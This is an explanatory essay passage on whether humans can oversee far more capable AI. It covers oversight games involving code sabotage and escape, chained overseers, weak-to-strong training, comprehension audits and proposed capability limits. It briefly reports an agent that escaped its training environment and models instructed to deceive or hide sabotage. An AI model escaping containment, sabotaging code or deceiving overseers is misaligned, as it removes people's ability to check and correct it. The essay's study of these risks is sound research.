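Engels and colleagues then turned to four games that are more like oversight. One was a debate in front of a judge. The others involved finding a hidden opponent in a group, spotting sabotage in a computer program, and stopping an AI from escaping its developers in a role-played story. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the AI were 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

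| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Spotting sabotage in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher figure is not directly comparable with those for the other three games, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the others. The figures also depend on the difficulty of each game as well as the gap, since some games are harder than others even for an overseer as capable as the AI.

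The games differed in which side gained more from greater capability. In debate, more capable models were better judges but did no better as debaters, perhaps because each debater faced an opponent who was trying just as hard. In the code game, more capable models gained much more as saboteurs than as overseers because they more often managed to write sabotaged code that worked. Overseers caught their working sabotage about as often as they caught the weaker models' attempts, which makes the result less alarming than it sounds. The sabotage was fairly crude, and a human would often have found it obvious.

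These percentages are a poor guide to superhuman AI. The fourteen models had general ratings that spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so the researchers had to extend their fitted lines to reach a gap of 400, and they assumed that neither side's skill would level off before that point. The models date from early 2025 or before, and no human played the overseer. The models were also told to deceive, which may be quite different from having learned to deceive in training. Even the measure of general ability could fail for a superhuman AI, since it relies on ordinary people to judge which of two answers is better.

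The study is more useful for its method, which the grid company could adapt. When it plants faults in old schedules, it could have several AI models, from weak to strong, hide them, and record what share of each model's faults the engineer catches. If her success rate barely changes from the weakest model to the strongest, she has some reason to expect to cope with the next one. A steep fall would warn the company before it buys anything. The test would still be weak evidence about a model far more capable than those tested, and it would measure how well she resists an AI that is working against her, rather than how well she understands an honest one.

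### A chain of overseers

If a wide gap is the problem, people could try to cross it in small steps. They would oversee an AI slightly more capable than themselves and, once they trusted it, use it to oversee a slightly more capable one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. AI companies have similar plans to have each generation of AI help study the next.

Suppose that, for both sides, each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. The final AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, but its skill at evading oversight equals the first overseer's skill at catching it. In Engels and colleagues' terms, the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0. This assumption is generous to the overseer, who would beat an AI of the same general ability 91% of the time.

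With $n$ equal steps, each AI is $400/n$ points above its overseer in general ability, so the overseer leads by $400 - 400/n$ points in the game. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is

$$p(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-1 + 1/n}}\right)^{n}.$$

The last column of the table gives the results without the generous assumption, for a game in which an overseer and an AI of equal general ability each win half the time.

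| Steps | Each step succeeds | Whole chain succeeds | Whole chain, if equals win half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 52.0% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 30.6% | 0.03% |

Going from one step to two helps because it raises each overseer's lead from zero to 200 points. Going from three steps to four raises it only from 267 points to 300. The lead can never reach 400, so every step has at least a 9% chance of failure, however small the step. Beyond two steps, adding another lowers the overall chance of success, because the narrower gap at each step doesn't make up for the extra chance to fail.

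In the evenly matched game, splitting the gap across a chain of overseers lowers the chance of success because no overseer is ever ahead, so it is best to oversee the final AI directly. But a chain can help a lot if overseers have a large natural advantage. Suppose an overseer would lead an AI of equal general ability by 1,500 points, and the final AI is 2,000 points above the first overseer. Direct oversight would succeed about 5% of the time, and a chain of five steps about 99%. A chain is therefore worth building only for tasks where catching a bad decision is much easier than hiding one.

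The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a mistake at one step could make mistakes at later steps more likely. A company would also have to repeat the process as it built better models. If each chain worked 57.7% of the time, the chance of two successes in a row would be about 33%.

Even if oversight works at every step of the chain, people have judged only the first AI. If the engineer relies on a scheduler that the fifth AI in a chain approved, she is also trusting four earlier approvals that she couldn't have given herself.

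### Can a weak teacher train a stronger student?

Developers can use an overseer's verdicts to train an AI, as well as to stop bad decisions. If the AI learned only to copy the verdicts, it would copy the overseer's mistakes too. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the trained AI often outperforms its overseer. They worked at OpenAI, whose best model was then GPT-4, and used small language models in place of human supervisors.

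They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to see how well it could possibly do. The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance between the teacher and this ceiling that the student covers:

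$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

Students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

- On 22 language tasks, such as recognising the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Rewarding it for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%.
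- On chess puzzles, the weakest teachers gave a PGR close to zero, while teachers only slightly weaker than the student gave more than 40%.
- When the task was to predict which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

The last task is the most like oversight, since it involves judging whether an answer is good, and it had the worst results. The effect of a wider capability gap also varied by task. With a given teacher, a stronger student recovered more of the performance gap on the language tasks but less on chess.

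Burns and colleagues also tried a chain, in which a small model teaches a medium-sized one, which then teaches a larger one. This worked better on chess than crossing the whole gap at once, but it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all with people's preferences. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports better results from a chain that discards doubtful labels. A small network uses the teacher's internal activity to estimate which of its labels are correct, and the student learns only from those before becoming the next teacher. We have no similar readout of a human teacher's brain, although people can say how sure they are.

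Students can outperform their teachers because they have knowledge of their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that is right 60% of the time, learns from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, and ends up at 75%, which is possible if the two know different things. Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, for a simple kind of network, a weak teacher's labels can draw out something the student partly learned in its earlier training.

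Suppose the engineer labels a thousand old schedules as safe or unsafe and makes some careless mistakes. An AI that already understands electricity grids may find that "safe" explains her labels better than any other simple rule, and learn to judge safety more accurately than she does. But if she always overlooks optimistic weather forecasts, "what this engineer approves" will explain her labels better than "safe". Burns and colleagues worry that superhuman models will be more likely to imitate human errors, because they will know a great deal about how people think. The student models in their experiments had probably learned much less about a smaller model's errors, so they may have been less likely to imitate them.

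They also point out that their students were trained on huge amounts of text by people who could do these tasks well. No such text exists for abilities beyond any human's, so those may be harder for a weak teacher to draw out.

### What a student can't get from its teacher

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study a small network that teaches one of unlimited size. The student starts with no knowledge and sees only the teacher's predictions. It learns the main pattern early and copies the teacher's mistakes later, so it can beat the teacher if training stops in between.

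In the best case, the student's error is about the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 1% of the size of what it is trying to predict, the student's can be around 0.01%. But this requires a teacher that can represent every part of the pattern. Oliveira and Paquette write that the student "cannot recover what the teacher could not represent", so if the teacher can't represent some part, the student can reduce the error by at most a constant factor, no matter when training stops.

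If the engineer understands how lines overload but sometimes misreads a figure, an AI could learn from her and make fewer errors. But if she has no idea that two particular faults can set each other off, her labels contain no information about it. A real AI would start with some knowledge, and might have learned about such faults from engineering textbooks. The theorem doesn't rule out drawing on that knowledge. It covers only very simple networks, and it relies on an approximation that the paper tests numerically but doesn't prove for them.

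Earlier training doesn't remove every limit, though. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined hundreds of snapshots of language models at different stages of their initial training. Students began to outperform their teachers only after enough of this training. In their theory, the student improves at first, then levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's bias. Awano and Suzuki's guarantee similarly extends only to an accuracy that depends partly on the teacher's error.

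Collecting more labels may not help. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that in some simple models a student beats its teacher only with a moderate number of labels. It learns little from too few, and starts to learn the teacher's errors when there are too many. They cite a large study of language models in which performance also declined with too many labels, even when the student was far more capable than its teacher. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found similarly that when the gap was wide, students often improved and then got worse before they had gone through all the labels once.

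Wide gaps also cause problems in practice. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) trained models with seven or eight billion parameters on answers written by smaller models. One of the larger models initially averaged 35.2 on two tests of following instructions. Simple training on a weaker model's answers lowered its score to 23.4, and the confidence method that had worked well on Burns and colleagues' language tasks resulted in a score of 25.3. A new method that filters out some of the weaker model's noise raised the score to 52.7, but the gains were smaller when the weaker model was further behind.

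In the most striking recent success, AI agents did the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, first spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. Another of their methods, tested on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, improved the result by only half a point, which could easily have been chance.

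The agents also had help that no overseer of a superhuman AI would have. They could submit as many attempts as they liked, and each time they received a score based on the correct answers. Such feedback makes it much easier to find a way for a student to learn from a poor teacher.

### Better training and particular decisions

Weak-to-strong training could make an AI's decisions better without making them easier to judge. If the engineer's labels produce a scheduler that is right more often than she is, she will usually be wrong when she disagrees with it, but she can't tell from a particular schedule whether she is right this time. She may not know how accurate the scheduler is either, because she lacks the correct answers that Burns and colleagues used to measure accuracy.

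So this research is relevant to whether the AI will deserve trust when people can't judge its decisions on their merits. It doesn't rebut the part of the capability-gap argument about people's ability to judge those decisions. If the results held for much wider gaps, fewer bad decisions would reach the overseer, and she could tolerate a lower chance of catching each one.

Burns and colleagues also hope to train AI systems that assess other systems' work, for example by flagging dangerous code. Such an assessor might notice problems that its human teachers would miss. The engineer could then send back any schedule it flagged, but she would be relying on the assessor's judgement instead of the scheduler's.

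## What control is left if decisions cannot be judged on their merits?

Suppose the capability-gap argument holds for at least one decision. The grid company's AI proposes a plan for a once-in-fifty-years storm, and nobody can follow the reasons for it. Such storms are too rare for the AI to have a track record, and when two other AI systems debate the plan, the engineer does no better than chance at picking the right side. She can still approve or reject the plan, but her verdict no longer depends on whether it is good.

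### If everything depends on the AI's values

One answer is that the only control left would be the AI having the right values. If the engineer's veto is no more reliable than a coin toss, the town's safety depends on what the AI is trying to achieve and how skilled it is. But Aguirre denies that people could meaningfully control even a perfectly aligned superintelligence. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, similarly write that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

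The engineer can't tell whether the storm plan is good, but she can still limit what the AI does, so its values aren't all that matters. She can decide whether it only writes the plan or also operates the switches. She can try the plan in one district, insist on steps that a crew could undo within an hour, or not use the AI for storms at all. These limits reduce the damage from a bad plan, and she can set them without following the AI's reasoning. Relying on the AI's values also takes human judgement, because somebody has to decide whether those values are right, using evidence about its training and behaviour.

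The best defence of the answer is that limits only work if the AI can't or won't get around them. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost considers how a superintelligent system could remain open to correction. It might genuinely value accepting constraints, but ensuring that is the alignment problem again. Its design might make escape impossible however capable it is, but nobody has shown how to design it that way. Or it might not be capable enough to escape, which contradicts the assumption that it is far more capable than people. Rost leaves open whether an AI might also conclude that it should accept correction because keeping people's trust helps it govern well.

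The contradiction arises only if the AI is superhuman at escaping. An AI could be better than any human at scheduling outages and still be hopeless at breaking into a control room. But developers can't assume that a general-purpose system will be bad at escaping. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped its restricted training environment. It therefore makes sense to want both good values and limits, in case one fails.

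### Judging the rules instead of each decision

People could also judge the goals and rules behind an AI's decisions instead of judging each decision. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes this for programming teams whose AI agents produce more code, or harder code, than anyone can review. The people responsible would approve a short written record of the project's decisions and contracts. A decision might be which of two designs to use and why, and a contract might be a promise to another team that a certain number will always be in kilowatts. Automatic checks would then compare every change with the record.

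Gholinejad argues that people should keep authority over decisions even when an AI can predict the consequences better than they can, because decisions involve trade-offs among things the owners must answer for, such as cost, risk and obligations to users. By the same reasoning, a superhuman AI might predict exactly how much a cheaper storm plan raises the chance of a blackout, but the company and its regulator should still decide whether the saving is worth it.

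A simple model shows why reading the changes stops working. Suppose agents make $r$ changes a day, each of which relies on $k$ pieces of project knowledge, and each piece has a probability $s$ of being out of date. People review a fraction $\rho$ of the changes and notice a problem of this kind with probability $d$. The number of changes that rest on outdated knowledge and still get through is

$$r\left[1-(1-s)^k\right](1-\rho d).$$

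The table below assumes that people can review 100 changes a day. The other values are Gholinejad's illustrative ones: five pieces of knowledge per change, an 80% chance that a reviewer notices, and a 90% chance that an automatic check does.

| Changes a day | Safeguard | Knowledge out of date | Changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | People read them all | 5% | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | People read 100 | 5% | 208 |
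| 1,000 | Automatic checks on all | 5% | 23 |
| 1,000 | Automatic checks on all | 1% | 4.9 |

With ten times as many changes, the team needs both automatic checks and a much more accurate record to get back to roughly where it started. These figures are not measurements, and a change based on outdated knowledge may still be right. Gholinejad has built a system like this but has not yet reported evidence that it works.

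The weak point is the record, because a check against an outdated rule will approve an outdated plan. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nearly half had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the median file that mentioned locations within the project, 9.5% to 22% of those locations didn't exist, depending on how one interprets the references. If the grid company's list of hospitals is equally out of date, a storm plan could follow every rule and still cut power to a new hospital.

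Even an up-to-date rulebook covers only what its writers anticipated. Conitzer's ants, for example, would never have thought to forbid anteater farms. People may also relax good rules for good reasons. Rost describes three ways this could happen: legislatures give a successful AI more responsibilities, a crisis forces it to act beyond its mandate and people approve afterwards, or problems extend beyond its assigned area. Even if each step is sensible and democratic, people could end up with little authority.

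### Knowing what a system can do

Another answer is the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand the system and take responsibility for it, but not to follow each decision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents that act continuously. In its example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but if she looked only at monthly totals, she could miss that it had been revealing unpublished results to journalists.

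Baum and colleagues propose that she write a *normative agenda* beforehand, setting out rules, values and when the agent must refer a message to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. Managers delegate to people similarly, but a human assistant picks up many of the group's values from colleagues and can ask about the rest. Baum and colleagues think she can't rely on an AI to do this, so she has to spell out much more. She must also explain herself when something goes wrong, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

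The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that machine learning pushes scientists out of the centre of their own work, because they can't translate what a neural network has learned into terms they understand. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, replies that scientists can keep control of other important parts of the process. On this account, control comes in degrees and grows as scientists become better able to show that a method meets their field's standards and to explain, in the field's terms, how it reached its result.

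The objection to relying on tracing is that people may not know a superhuman system's limits. Ratti mentions networks that classify medical images as cancerous or healthy from non-medical information accidentally included in the picture, and others that fail when someone alters a few pixels. Scientists find it hard to anticipate such errors. Similarly, KataGo seemed superhuman at Go until researchers trained another program to search for its weaknesses.

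Finding the upper limit of what a system can do is just as hard. Although passing a test shows that an AI has an ability, it may fail only because nobody found the right way to draw that ability out. People could therefore sincerely believe they understand a system and be wrong, like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's commanders who overestimate their weapon. Making someone answerable wouldn't fix this. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control.

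Tracing is still useful because it helps a company decide where to use an AI. After years of tests in ordinary weather, the engineer might know the scheduler's strengths and weaknesses well enough to answer for its routine work. But nobody would know how it would perform in the great storm. The condition isn't met there, and the company should be very reluctant to let the AI act alone.

### Testing whether anyone still understands

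The remaining answer is to avoid the problem by keeping AI work within human understanding. This may matter most in research on AI itself, since mistakes there could carry over into later systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of such research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it. According to the paper, automation produces detailed logs and could give researchers more time to read them, but researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

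Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. They report that Anthropic's AI was leading 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Leading meant that the AI completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result, which the person could do without understanding it.

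They also studied changes to public AI software from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor increased their code output by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Cleaner code might partly explain the drop, but we would also expect it if reviewers were paying less attention.

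In a *comprehension audit*, independent experts would choose a piece of work, such as a new method of training a model, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting would resemble a thesis defence, but at short notice so that nobody could cram, and the researchers would have to answer without help from an AI. At least one of them would need a thorough understanding of each important aspect of the design, the code and the process behind it, but only good familiarity with the results and their analysis.

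If the team failed, it would have to stop developing the work, and the company couldn't release anything that depended on it until the team had fixed the gap in understanding. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release. Bodkin and colleagues don't want individuals to suffer for failing, since fear would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

By checking randomly selected work, the audits would estimate how much of a company's total work somebody there understands. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one piece in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. But 17 passes in a row would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 16%.

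The audits have a serious gap because a team could pass without knowing why its model behaves as it does. Researchers wouldn't have to explain a model's internal workings or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the industry generally knows, which is reasonable, since otherwise everyone would fail. A team could also understand a design perfectly and still be wrong about whether it is safe. No company has yet tried the audits, so nobody knows whether auditors would agree on what counts as understanding, or whether competing companies would accept the delays.

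Still, the proposal makes practical use of the capability-gap argument. If an AI designed a training method that nobody could explain, the responsible team would fail its audit and the work would stop. The company wouldn't have to predict when its staff would no longer be able to follow the AI's work, because the audits would give it a good chance of noticing.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

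OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes limiting the AI systems themselves. AI companies would agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But as Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) is harsher, and in a commentary with the same title calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

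Any limit needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI favours *perplexity*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text, and its perplexity is lower when it gives more probability to the fragments that actually come next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that companies could compare their models this way and base shared safety standards on the results.

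OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct fragment rose from $e^{-0.99} \approx 37\%$ to $e^{-0.76} \approx 47\%$. A modest change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do, and you can't tell from the loss alone when people will stop being able to follow the model.

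Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and welcomes shared measures, but argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results. In Kaplan's figures, as The Rupture Brief reports them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Each company also tests on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at one may not mean the same as 0.76 at another.

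Kaplan also worries that companies under such a limit would rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. This is a particular problem for overseers, because rewarding results that people approve of can teach a model to make flawed work more convincing. Some evidence suggests that progress would continue by such routes. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* looked at reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models. If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

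Even a better measure of the model than perplexity would not capture the capability gap, which also depends on the task and the overseer. A single limit could be too strict for weather forecasting, where every forecast can be checked against the weather, and too loose for safety research, where people may not notice a mistake in time.

Any such limit also reduces performance. A programming team that can review 100 changes a day would have to forgo nine-tenths of the output of agents that could make 1,000. Rost argues that quality would suffer too, because an AI whose advantage comes from thinking in ways that people can't would lose that advantage if it had to reason only in ways they could follow. Mathematicians would still not have accepted the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis if they had required somebody to understand it first. Companies that slow down may also fall behind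 those that don't. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's pause in September came at "a real competitive cost". These losses may be worth accepting where a mistake would be irreversible, but there is little reason to accept them where people can check the results in other ways.

### Government by a mind nobody can follow

Rost argues that there would be something wrong with an AI having political authority even if the outcomes were good. Suppose a superintelligent system verifies compliance with treaties. It honestly tries to do its job, and elected institutions must regularly renew its mandate and can legally dismiss it. Rost thinks this arrangement would still fail two standard tests of legitimate government, because both assume *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern.

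The philosopher John Rawls held that political power must be justifiable by *public reason*, meaning reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens can't accept or reject reasons they are unable to follow. Rost distinguishes this problem from ordinary secrecy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its developer kept its workings secret. The developer could have solved that problem by disclosing them, but disclosure wouldn't help if no human could follow an AI's reasoning.

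The other test is *non-domination*, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defends. On this view, people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Citizens can avoid domination by officials whom they can challenge and replace. But if an AI is so far beyond them that they can't tell when to object, or couldn't remove it if they tried, they are unfree even if it treats them well.

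Rost compares oversight of AI with oversight of central banks, which also make decisions that most citizens can't follow. The banks publish minutes and answer questions from legislators, and their leaders can be replaced at the next appointment. If the minutes are obscure, the questioning may still work. But each of these checks requires someone who can judge the bank's performance, which legislators can do with the help of economists. If nobody could judge an AI's performance, all the checks would fail together.

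An obvious objection is that tests drawn from democratic theory were bound to reject a ruler defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the tests aren't rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. This only partly answers the objection, since none of those institutions is beyond human understanding. The verdict also depends on why people can't follow the AI's reasons. If they lack only the time or training, experts might explain enough of the reasons for public debate, and public reason would fail much less completely.

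On the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *service conception*, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have, even if they can't follow its reasoning. Suppose the grid's AI tells a town to switch off its electric heaters for an hour during the storm. The residents already have good reason to avoid a blackout that could kill their neighbours. If they do better at avoiding one by following the AI than by using their own judgement, its instruction has authority over them, whether or not they understand the load calculations. This authority can be limited to certain people or subjects. Raz thought that a government's authority on drug safety might not bind an expert pharmacologist, and an AI could likewise have authority over power cuts but not over schools.

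The residents still need grounds to believe that the AI serves them better than they would serve themselves. Rost thinks this requires a track record they can compare with what would have happened otherwise. A very capable AI could make the comparison difficult by changing the whole grid, leaving no district as it was before. It could also predict which statistics people would judge it by, and improve those at the expense of things nobody measured. Rost adds that the AI might eventually be the only one able to tell whether the statistics still reflected what people cared about.

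People could protect the comparison to some extent by keeping a few districts under the old system and letting an independent body choose the statistics. They would also see some results for themselves, such as whether their lights stayed on. Rost suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can assess outcomes. That would let it handle routine power cuts, but perhaps not the plan for a storm that comes once in fifty years.

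Even an excellent record satisfies only the demand for public reason. It shows that the AI has used its power well, but Pettit objects to the AI having power that people can't control. To meet that objection, the residents would need to be able to dismiss the AI and manage without it. If the company no longer employed anyone who could run the grid by hand, the residents would have to keep the AI even if they voted to remove it.
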